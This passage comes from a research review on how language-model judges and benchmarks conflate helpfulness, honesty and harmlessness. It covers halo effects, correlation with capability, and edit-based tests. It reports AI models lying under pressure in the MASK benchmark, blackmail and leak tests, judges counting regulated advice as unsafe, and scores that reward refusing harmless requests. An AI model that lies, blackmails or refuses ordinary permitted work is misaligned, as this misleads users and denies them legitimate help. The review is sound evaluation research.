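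Roy and colleagues try to remove duplicates before scoring. They have a language model merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. This test resembles the earlier thought experiment about honesty and helpfulness. It keeps "factual accuracy about biology" separate from "factual accuracy about SQL", a database language. The distinction is reasonable because a response about one subject can't be marked on the other, but both criteria would still reflect the same general ability to get facts right.

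A rubric can avoid double counting and still measure many things that have little to do with which response is better. The first version of PReMISE had five times as many effective dimensions as AgentEval, but judgments made with it agreed with the labels less often. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the labels 82.0% of the time without a rubric. Roy and colleagues then replaced criteria that separated responses without favouring the preferred one, such as some about length. Agreement rose to 82.7%, while effective dimensions fell from 15 to 11.

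### Honesty and truthfulness in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback separates truthfulness, which concerns the facts, from honesty, which concerns the model's uncertainty. But Melikidze and colleagues used an honesty scale that scores confident answers by whether they are correct, so the two scales measure much the same thing for those answers.

A simplified example shows how much correlation the definitions alone could produce. The honesty marks for confident answers follow the scale, and the other marks are invented.

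| Response | Truthfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 5 | 5 |
| Correct but hesitant | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong but hesitant | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong and confident | 1 | 1 |

Suppose half the answers are correct, and one in ten of both the correct and the wrong answers is hesitant. A judge that applied both scales without error or halo effect would produce scores that correlate at 0.95. If half the answers in each group were hesitant, the correlation would fall to 0.71. The honesty score adds information only when a model expresses doubt, so its usefulness depends heavily on how often the models in the dataset do that.

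The rating instructions for three of the four aspects in the UltraFeedback average (truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness) reward correctness to some extent. A developer who wants honesty to count for a quarter of the score should check whether honesty ratings still differ among equally correct responses. Developers can also use the published ratings to compute the correlations between aspects, preferably among responses to the same prompt.

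The way these datasets produce responses allows another test of whether the judge distinguishes the aspects. Following UltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues randomly assigned a principle of helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty each time a model answered a prompt, to make the answers more varied. If the judge distinguishes the aspects, answers written under the honesty principle should gain more on honesty than on truthfulness. Equal gains would be harder to interpret, because the judge might have failed to separate the two, or the models might have responded to both principles in the same way.

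### Model judges and trained essay raters

High correlations in model judges' ratings would matter less if trained people's ratings showed similar ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, compared model judges with trained people in essay scoring. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the full data.

The main set was 977 practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The 12 judges were six Claude models (including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), three Amazon Nova models, two Llama models and Qwen3-32B. Each judge scored every essay three times on the exam's five competencies. Sunkavalli fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the scores and measured residual halo as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies.

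The ENEM essays came with one human score for each competency and no information about who gave it, so for the human comparison Sunkavalli used two sets of English essays (sets 7 and 8) that two trained raters had each marked on several traits. The planned comparison suggested that the model judges had more halo, with an average residual halo of 0.264 against 0.148 for the human raters. The difference of 0.116 only just exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. The human average also combined very different results, with almost no residual halo on set 7 and 0.26 on set 8.

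This comparison used different essays, languages and criteria for people than for models. After seeing the result, Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the traits in the two English sets and analysed people and models together, which reversed the direction of the result.

| Residual halo | Model judges | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned comparison, different essays | 0.15 to 0.49, average 0.264 | 0.00 to 0.07 on set 7, 0.26 on set 8 |
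| Same essays, set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36, median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58, median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. On set 8, two judges fell between the two people. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence of more halo in the models than in human raters, but calls the question unresolved until someone repeats the same-essay comparison with a preregistered plan. Sunkavalli also admits that the second check might never have happened if the first had given the opposite result.

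Residual halo among the human raters was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the model judges were included, even though the human marks were the same. Residual halo depends on the statistical model's estimate of an essay's true quality, which uses the marks from all the raters in the analysis.

Suppose that, after adjustment for severity, two people give an essay 5 on every trait and 11 model judges give it 3. If the expected mark is the average, it is 5 when only the people are analyzed, which leaves no residual. When all 13 raters are analyzed, it is about 3.3. Both people then have a residual of +1.7 on every trait, which looks like a strong halo effect, while the judges have residuals of only −0.3. The people might have liked the essay too much, or they might have seen merit that all the judges missed.

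The second comparison may therefore favour the model judges, which greatly outnumbered the people. Using the same essays removed one serious problem, but a fair comparison would also need an estimate of quality that doesn't depend mainly on either group. Equal numbers of people and models would help, although the models may still resemble one another more than the people do.

The same caution applies to differences between the judges. On the Portuguese essays, all six Claude models had residual halo between 0.15 and 0.22, while Nova 2 Lite had 0.49. The Claude models may have less halo, but they made up half of the panel, so impressions they shared strongly influenced the estimated quality. Newer versions didn't consistently have lower residual halo. It fell from 0.38 for Llama 3.3 to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 for Nova Lite to 0.49 for Nova 2 Lite.

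Raw correlations between the competencies don't clearly differ between people and models either. For the Portuguese essays, they averaged 0.64 in the human scores and between 0.48 and 0.79 in the models' scores, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli warns that much of this correlation comes from real differences between students, since good writers tend to do well on several competencies. In a further test, scoring each competency in a separate call lowered residual halo, which suggests that a shared impression within one call causes some of that halo.

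### Newer judges and safety ratings

The newest judges in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which Sunkavalli tested only on essays. Newer models have since replaced both. The very high correlations on Arena-Hard-Auto come from judges released in 2025 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. Stronger models may follow separate definitions more carefully, but results were mixed across successive Nova and Llama versions, which is a reason to test this for each judge.

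In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rate safety and helpfulness separately, along with four related qualities such as whether the response included warnings. They measured how much the judges agreed with one another and with themselves, rather than how their safety and helpfulness ratings correlated, but the results show why that correlation could differ greatly between judges.

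In one part of the study, GPT-4o-mini wrote 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Haiku rated most of these responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges disagreed. Haiku could therefore rate a detailed, practical answer about an investment as helpful but unsafe, while another judge rated it as helpful and safe. The difference may come from the judges' criteria for safety, with no halo effect in either judge's ratings.

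GPT-4o-mini, which was also one of the judges, apparently gave all of these responses the same safety rating. Its agreement across the original English responses and five translations was 100%, and the chance-corrected agreement statistic was undefined, which happens when ratings don't vary. Adding such a rating to a composite score would not change how the responses compare, whatever weight safety was given. To find out whether a judge counts helpfulness and harmlessness twice, a developer needs prompts that lead to both safe and unsafe responses, with helpful and unhelpful examples of each.

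## Comparisons across models: shared capability and trade-offs

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when answers are checked against a fixed key and no rater's impression can affect the scores. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. A model that can recall the correct dose can give a useful, true and safe answer, while a weaker model that states too high a dose loses marks on all three counts. The resulting correlation between the ratings is true covariance, not a scoring mistake. But capability doesn't help with every kind of safety. A model that is better at chemistry could also give a poisoner better help, and whether it does depends largely on how its developer trained it.

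### Correlation across models and within one model

Suppose three models each give a cautious, a moderate and a bold answer to the same question. Bolder answers are more useful because they make firmer recommendations, but they express less uncertainty. Each cell in the table gives the helpfulness mark, then the honesty mark.

| Invented marks | Weak model | Middling model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
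| Cautious answer | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Moderate answer | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Bold answer | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Average | 2, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The models' average scores for helpfulness and honesty have a correlation of 1, because stronger models do better on both. Within each model the correlation is −1, because an answer loses a mark for honesty for every extra mark it gains for helpfulness. Across all nine answers the correlation is 0.

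If a leaderboard adds the two averages, the models score 4, 6 and 8, and the total counts their general strength twice. But any one model's three answers all have the same total, so a developer can't use it to train that model to prefer one answer over another. A developer who saw only the leaderboard might merge the two criteria as duplicates, even though they conflict in every comparison between answers from the same model.

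### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how far safety benchmarks track general capability. Their title is a word for presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They started with 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and put the scores in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardized each column and found the first principal component, $PC_1$, which gives the weights for the sum that varies most between models. The capability score of model $i$ is

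$$\text{capability}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

For chat models, this number accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that higher scores always meant safer models.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
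| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a model judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Responses that users vote for | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
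| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. Tests of moral knowledge seemed to correlate with capability more than tests of behaviour did, but Ren and colleagues warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

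The choice of benchmarks can therefore determine how much a composite score depends on capability. Suppose a developer adds standardized scores from MT-Bench for helpfulness, TruthfulQA for honesty and ETHICS for harmlessness. If these tests share nothing except capability, and we treat the rank correlations as Pearson correlations, capability accounts for about 85% of the variance in the total. If the developer instead measures honesty by sycophancy and harmlessness by human jailbreaks, the figure is about 2%, because capability raises the helpfulness score but lowers the other two, and these effects mostly cancel.

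The scoring formula can also mix accuracy into a measure of honesty. One sign of honesty is calibration, which means that a model is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. Some researchers measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the score also depends on accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and the Brier score, and 0.20 between accuracy and a measure of calibration error alone.

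Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar contrast on R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. A metric that averages a model's success on the safe and the unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation fell to 0.16 for a metric that uses the same labels but counts only how often the model recognizes safe records as safe.

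A safety test can correlate highly with capability and still measure something else, because developers who can afford to train larger models may also spend more on safety. The chat models in *Safetywashing*, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are also long out of date, and a benchmark's correlation with capability can change.

### Separating honesty from accuracy

Larger models at first scored lower on TruthfulQA because they repeated popular misconceptions more often, but scores later rose with size. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that such truthfulness tests mostly measure accuracy. They designed MASK to measure honesty separately by comparing what a model asserts with what it appears to believe.

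Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that creates a reason to misstate the fact, and record its statement, $S$.
2. They ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief, $B$.
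3. A model judge extracts the answers, and a program compares them. The model has lied if $S \neq B$. It is accurate if $B$ matches the truth.

When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their results agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but also to lie more often. Training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie. The next table shows four of these models.

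| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.7% | 28.3% | 45.0% | 40.6% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |

The honesty score is hard to interpret because it counts evasions, refusals and cases without a consistent belief the same as honest statements. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest published honesty score, 86.9%, although it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of cases. Its high score may be a result of limited knowledge. Across the 32 models with published results, the honesty score has a rank correlation of −0.55 with accuracy, which suggests that more accurate models are clearly less honest. Explicit honesty, however, has a correlation of only about 0.10 with accuracy, which suggests little relationship between the two.

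Ren and colleagues checked for this problem by leaving out examples where a model had no consistent belief, which weakened the negative correlation with computation. The correlation disappeared on a stricter measure, for which they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure.

MASK tests only one part of honesty, whether a model makes false statements under pressure. It doesn't measure whether the model leaves out important facts or expresses appropriate doubt, which UltraFeedback's definition of honesty emphasizes.

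### Honesty defined as knowledge

Feuer and colleagues found that model judges' verdicts closely followed style, and proposed SOS-Bench, a benchmark with known answers, as an alternative. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 test items in total, and divides them into three groups: instruction following to measure helpfulness, safety to measure harmlessness, and world knowledge to measure honesty. One model counts as more honest than another if and only if it does significantly better on world knowledge.

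They reason that a model can't tell the truth without knowing it. They acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge, and offer the definition as a stopgap until objective measures exist. The definition is weak because a model can know the truth and say something else. On MASK, Grok 2 was far more accurate than Llama 2 70B but lied more than twice as often, so ranking the two by knowledge would reverse their order on honesty. Under this definition, a model that knows little also gets no credit for admitting it.

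The overlap here comes from how the criteria are defined. If a developer adds a knowledge score labelled "honesty" to an instruction-following score labelled "helpfulness", a generally stronger model will tend to gain on both. Feuer and colleagues avoid adding or weighting scores by calling one model better aligned than another only if it does better on all three of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. General capability can still help a model meet two of these three conditions.

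The definition also changes how to interpret their training results. They further trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback preferences.

| Change in score after preference training | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu version | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie version | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat version | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

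Preference training made all three models more harmless but less accurate on knowledge questions, although some of the changes are too small to be statistically significant. If knowledge is counted as honesty, the models also became less honest, but the scores don't show that they misrepresented what they knew.

### Several kinds of safety

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more recent study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%.

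They named the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, lie at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, lies at the other. The second factor, truthfulness, had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, while the third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with it.

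These factor names are approximate. The truthfulness factor includes Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between two and three factors. They included no capability benchmarks, so their analysis doesn't show how much of the truthfulness factor is general knowledge.

Their correlations do show how an average of safety benchmarks can go wrong. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and each correlated with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. If a developer averages the three standardized scores and both negative correlations are −0.72, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench each account for about 62% of the average's variance, and OR-Bench-Hard accounts for −23%. A model could then raise its average by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give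 this as a reason to report the abilities separately and to justify the weights in any combined score.

Wang and colleagues compared safety with capability more directly, using knowledge tests to measure the capability of up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Capability had a rank correlation of 0.60 with success on multi-step retail tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they extended the comparison to about 40 models, the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34 and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks became −0.16, but these changes were within statistical uncertainty.

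Comparing only a few models can easily suggest a trade-off that doesn't exist. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between a model's score for recognizing safe records on R-Judge and its safety on AgentHarm, a test of harmful multi-step tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven from those 18 had a correlation with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

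AgentHarm also scores incompetence as safety, because it gives an agent that tries a harmful task and fails the same credit as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but was one of the weakest on a test of graduate-level science. A negative correlation between capability and such a score could simply mean that more capable models complete more of the harmful tasks they attempt.

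Other results also suggest that more capable models do not reliably behave more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents in areas such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark based on human rights, covers newer models, including several from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but only 0.11 higher on avoiding harm.

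### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even when raters judge both correctly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate human preferences for each. Crowdworkers produced the harmlessness data by writing prompts intended to provoke harmful responses, according to a follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not focus on honesty because they thought other techniques might suit it better.

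Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A reward model that had learned nothing relevant to harmlessness would pick the more harmless response about half the time. The much lower accuracy means that the models trained mainly on helpfulness had learned to score responses higher for features that made them less harmless, such as complying with whatever the user asked.

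The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the prompts, since a more compliant answer to a request for help with a crime is usually more harmful. Suppose the two ratings correlate at 0.3 among answers to each ordinary prompt and at −0.8 among answers to each provocative one. The average correlation is then 0.19 if a tenth of the prompts are provocative and −0.25 if half are. A developer who used the first figure to adjust the weights for the second dataset would be correcting for a positive correlation when the actual one is negative.

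A model can do well on both helpfulness and harmlessness even though the two criteria conflict. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on both kinds of preference were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only to be helpful.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", one response followed the request more fully and had a better structure, so it ranked higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness. A single overall preference would hide this disagreement. Because the same annotators gave both rankings, their general impressions of the responses could still have affected the results.

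Their training method also kept the two criteria apart. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harmfulness. Unlike a weighted sum, the limit is meant to stop extra helpfulness from making up for harm, though the paper notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within it.

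A related dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), includes both separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and single overall preferences for the same responses. Researchers can use it to study which quality influenced people's overall choices more when the two conflicted.

The way harmlessness is defined can also hide its conflict with helpfulness. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that researchers are moving away from equating safety with refusal, and that some now require safe answers to be helpful too. Under the rating instructions in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a bare refusal scores 0 for harmlessness, and only detailed, well-reasoned responses score 2 or 3. This makes sense if a good explanation steers the user away from harm. But if helpfulness is also scored separately, a composite of the two scores rewards the explanation twice, and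 long responses may benefit most.

### Whether an honesty score should exclude capability

Suppose that models typically score 40 on a truthfulness test, plus 5 for each unit of capability.

| Invented data | Capability | Truthfulness | Expected from capability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 8 | 78 | 80 | −2 |
| Model Q | 4 | 66 | 60 | +6 |

A buyer who wants correct answers should choose P. A wrong answer can mislead customers whether it comes from ignorance or deception, so subtracting the effect of capability would remove information the buyer needs. But if the buyer scores knowledge separately, adding the truthfulness score will count knowledge twice, and a measure like MASK would add more information.

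The buyer should still look at the actual rate of lies. If larger models lie more often, a model that lies in 45% of cases when its size predicts 50% will look good after adjusting for size, but customers will still get lies in 45% of cases.

A researcher testing a method for making models more honest has a better reason to exclude capability, because a larger model could raise a truthfulness score even if the method had no effect. In this example, Q is the more interesting model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that don't correlate with it. They also caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

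Testing the same model with and without the method is often simpler. In the MASK study, Ren and colleagues added an instruction to Llama 2 7B's prompts telling it to be honest and truthful, and its honesty score rose by 12.2 percentage points. The instruction couldn't have given the model more general knowledge, so greater capability doesn't explain the gain, although some of the gain could have come from evasive answers.

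When researchers can only compare different models, the adjusted scores depend on which models they include and how they measure capability. Wang and colleagues, for example, used knowledge tests that don't measure planning or tool use. Subtracting capability would also hide a real improvement in honesty if more capable models are better at recognizing what they don't know and therefore admit doubt when they should.

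## Experiments that change one quality or the way scores are requested

Honesty and helpfulness ratings may rise together across ordinary responses because the more honest responses are also more helpful. An experiment can rule this out by changing one quality of a response and keeping the rest the same. If a rude version of an answer makes the same claims with the same certainty but gets a lower honesty score, the rater must be reacting to the rudeness. Researchers can also keep the responses the same and vary how they ask for the scores, for example by requesting each criterion separately.

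### What an edit can isolate

In the model of a score used earlier, a rater's mark combines true quality $q$, general impression $g$, length $l$ and noise. If an editor makes many responses ruder, the noise averages out, and the average honesty mark (criterion 2) changes by

$$\Delta x_2 = \Delta q_2 + a_2\,\Delta g + b_2\,\Delta l,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average change that the edit causes. A clean edit changes neither honesty nor length, so only the middle term remains, and that term is the halo effect. It doesn't matter how strongly politeness and honesty correlate in ordinary responses, because the editor decides which versions are rude.

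| Average change in marks (invented data) | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten in a rude tone | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Rewritten in the original tone | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The second row controls for slips that any rewriting can introduce, and it reduces the part of the honesty drop that comes from rudeness from 0.5 to 0.4. This figure assumes that the editor kept every claim and expression of doubt. If the rewriting turned "I think so, but check the manual" into "Obviously, yes", the response became less honest, and part of the 0.4 drop reflects a correct judgement.

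Some edits can't test for halo because they affect several criteria at once. A wrong voltage in wiring instructions makes them less accurate, less useful and more dangerous, so even an unbiased rater would lower several scores. Under the honesty scale that Melikidze and colleagues used, a confident error should lower the honesty mark too. The best edits change something that the definition of the other criterion clearly excludes, such as tone when the other criterion is honesty. The rater also has to notice the edit, so an unchanged honesty mark after a rude rewrite is evidence against halo only if some other mark, such as one for politeness, went down.

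Attempts to hold a quality fixed can also overcorrect. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models. RewardBench's designers kept the better response in each pair no longer than the worse one, so that a preference for longer responses would not help. As a result, always choosing the shorter response gives the right answer on 59.7% of the pairs, so a bias against long responses would raise a judge's score.

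### Errors, sarcasm and confidence

In their 2024 study, Feuer and colleagues edited the answers of the small fine-tuned model that had beaten GPT-4 on Arena-Hard-Auto. They had GPT-4o-mini judge the edited answers and measured how much of the model's original score each edit removed.

| Change to every answer | Who made the change | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | GPT-4o-mini | 8% |
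| One important fact made wrong | The researchers | 13% |
| As short as possible | GPT-4o-mini | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | GPT-4o-mini | 96% |

The score is a win rate against a baseline model. If a model won half its comparisons, the factual errors would reduce its win rate to 43.5% and the sarcasm would reduce it to 2%.

Rewriting alone probably doesn't explain the largest losses, because GPT-4o-mini also rewrote the answers in bland wording and the loss was only 8%. But the edits differ in size. The sarcastic tone runs through a whole answer, whereas the factual error may affect one sentence of a long one. GPT-4o-mini may also have failed to penalize some errors because it didn't detect them. The gap between 13% and 96% therefore doesn't measure how much the judge values tone relative to truth. The result for the compressed answers is harder to interpret. GPT-4o-mini was told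 to keep every factual claim, but extreme compression can make an answer harder to follow, so some of the 63% loss may be deserved.

These losses are in the overall score, so they show how much the edits affected the verdict. To test for a halo effect, a researcher would check whether the sarcastic answers also received lower marks for correctness, even though their facts were the same. If they did, a composite score would penalize the tone under two criteria.

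A confident tone can affect human ratings of correctness in much the same way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which people marked errors in outputs generated with different degrees of assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted the error ratings, and people preferred more assertive outputs. If a confident tone makes errors harder to notice, it will raise both the correctness score and the rater's general liking of the output. An experiment like this needs an independent count of the errors in each output, because a model told to sound confident may also make different mistakes.

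The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training on human preferences may make models disproportionately more assertive. Overall preferences reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency, so a model could learn to sound certain faster than it learns to be accurate.

An honesty criterion ought to counteract this, since unjustified certainty should lower the score. Chen and colleagues tested whether model judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits broadened a claim's scope, as in changing "the drug may help adults over 60" to "the drug may help adults", and some made it stronger, as in changing "may help" to "helps". Other edits changed only the wording, format or length. Human annotators decided which edits altered the correct verdict, so that the test would not just compare one model's opinion with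 another's.

For each judge, they calculated

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{edit that preserves the claim}), \qquad R = P(\text{new verdict} \mid \text{edit that changes the claim}).$$

A good judge needs both a high $S$ and a high $R$, because a judge that gives every text the same verdict has $S = 1$ but $R = 0$. Across seven judges, Chen and colleagues found an average $S$ of 0.945 and an average $R$ of 0.319, meaning the judges changed their verdicts after 5.5% of the edits that should have made no difference and after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

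$S$ is high partly because of the method. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-offs that converted the judges' graded scores to verdicts, and they compared the judges at cut-offs where $S$ was at least 0.90. A less demanding cut-off would make the same judge more sensitive and less stable.

All seven judges were better at detecting broader scope than greater strength, with an average difference in $R$ of 0.121. UltraFeedback's definition of honesty depends on how a model expresses uncertainty. If a judge often misses changes in strength, such as the removal of "may", its honesty scores will depend more on other qualities, such as whether the answer is correct or well written. The honesty scores will then overlap with the scores for those qualities, even if the written definitions are distinct.

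### A direct test with an unrelated attribute

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for the halo effect by adding information instead of editing an answer. In each test, the model read a description of something a manager had to evaluate and rated one of its attributes on a seven-point scale. A second version of the test added a favourable or unfavourable description of a different attribute. A model showed the halo effect if, for instance, it rated a supplier's reliability higher after reading praise of the supplier's offices. Each model took 1,000 tests, five in each of 200 management scenarios.

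The usual form of their measure divides the change in the rating by the larger of the two ratings. It is positive if the rating moves in the direction of the added description. For example, if a rating rises from 4 to 6 after praise is added, the measure is 2 / 6, or 0.33.

| Model | Halo score |
|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 0.53 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 |
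| GPT-4o | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.14 |
| Random answers | −0.02 |

All 20 models, which are now old, had positive scores. The published average of 0.34 includes the random answers, and the language models alone average 0.35. Larger models were not reliably better. The two Llama 3.1 models have almost the same score, though one is about 50 times the size of the other. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest score, but this may not be a sign of good judgement, because it failed to choose an answer in 33% of cases across all of the study's bias tests.

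Some of the measured effect may be reasonable inference rather than error. A manager who knows almost nothing about a supplier's reliability could sensibly take well-run offices as weak evidence of a well-run company. Such an inference is more reasonable when the test gives less information about the attribute being rated. A judge of AI responses can read the whole text, so it has less need to guess correctness from style. The test is good evidence that favourable information about one attribute raises ratings of another, but the size of the effect may be quite different when a judge rates AI responses.

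### Scores that add up without separate judgements

A judge that gives attribute scores and an overall score appears to have based the overall score on the attribute scores. In *What makes the whole?*, Bhat and Varma tested this on four models, using three prompts and four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. Attribute scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in overall scores. To test whether the scores were causally connected, Bhat and Varma damaged one trait of a text at a time. They found that attribute scores could predict overall scores well even when the scores did not respond properly to the damage.

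An invented example shows why adding up is weak evidence. An editor makes a text less fluent but changes nothing else.

| Change in score | Fluency | Relevance | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that assesses each attribute | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Judge with one general impression | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each judge's overall score falls by the average drop in its three attribute scores, so an analysis of how the scores combine would not distinguish the judges. Only the changes in the individual attribute scores show that the second judge also lowered scores that should not have changed.

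Random error doesn't alter this much. Suppose a judge bases five attribute scores and an overall score on one impression with a variance of 1, and adds independent errors with a variance of 0.2 to each attribute score and 0.1 to the overall score. The attribute scores will then explain 87% of the variance in the overall score. This is within the range Bhat and Varma found, even though the judge never assessed any attribute separately.

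The judges also weighted the attributes differently from people. Bhat and Varma inferred how much each attribute counted and compared the order of importance with the human order, using Kendall's tau. This statistic is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from −0.07 to 0.20. For five attributes, which form ten pairs, 0.20 means that six pairs are in the same order and four are reversed, little better than chance. However, if a judge's scores all reflect one general impression, many sets of weights predict the overall score almost equally well. The inferred weights are then unstable, which could explain some of the mismatch with people.

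In this study, the structure of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variance in how judges combined their scores, while the choice of model accounted for 2.2%. Bhat and Varma conclude that the structure a developer imposes can matter more than any difference between judges. This is a reason to test changes to the procedure before paying for a more capable judge.

### One call or separate calls

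The simplest change is to ask for one criterion at a time, without showing the judge its other marks. Sunkavalli tested this with six of the cheaper judges on 125 of the Portuguese exam essays, using a separate call for each of the five competencies, or 3,750 calls in all. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. The test was exploratory because Sunkavalli added it after registering the main study.

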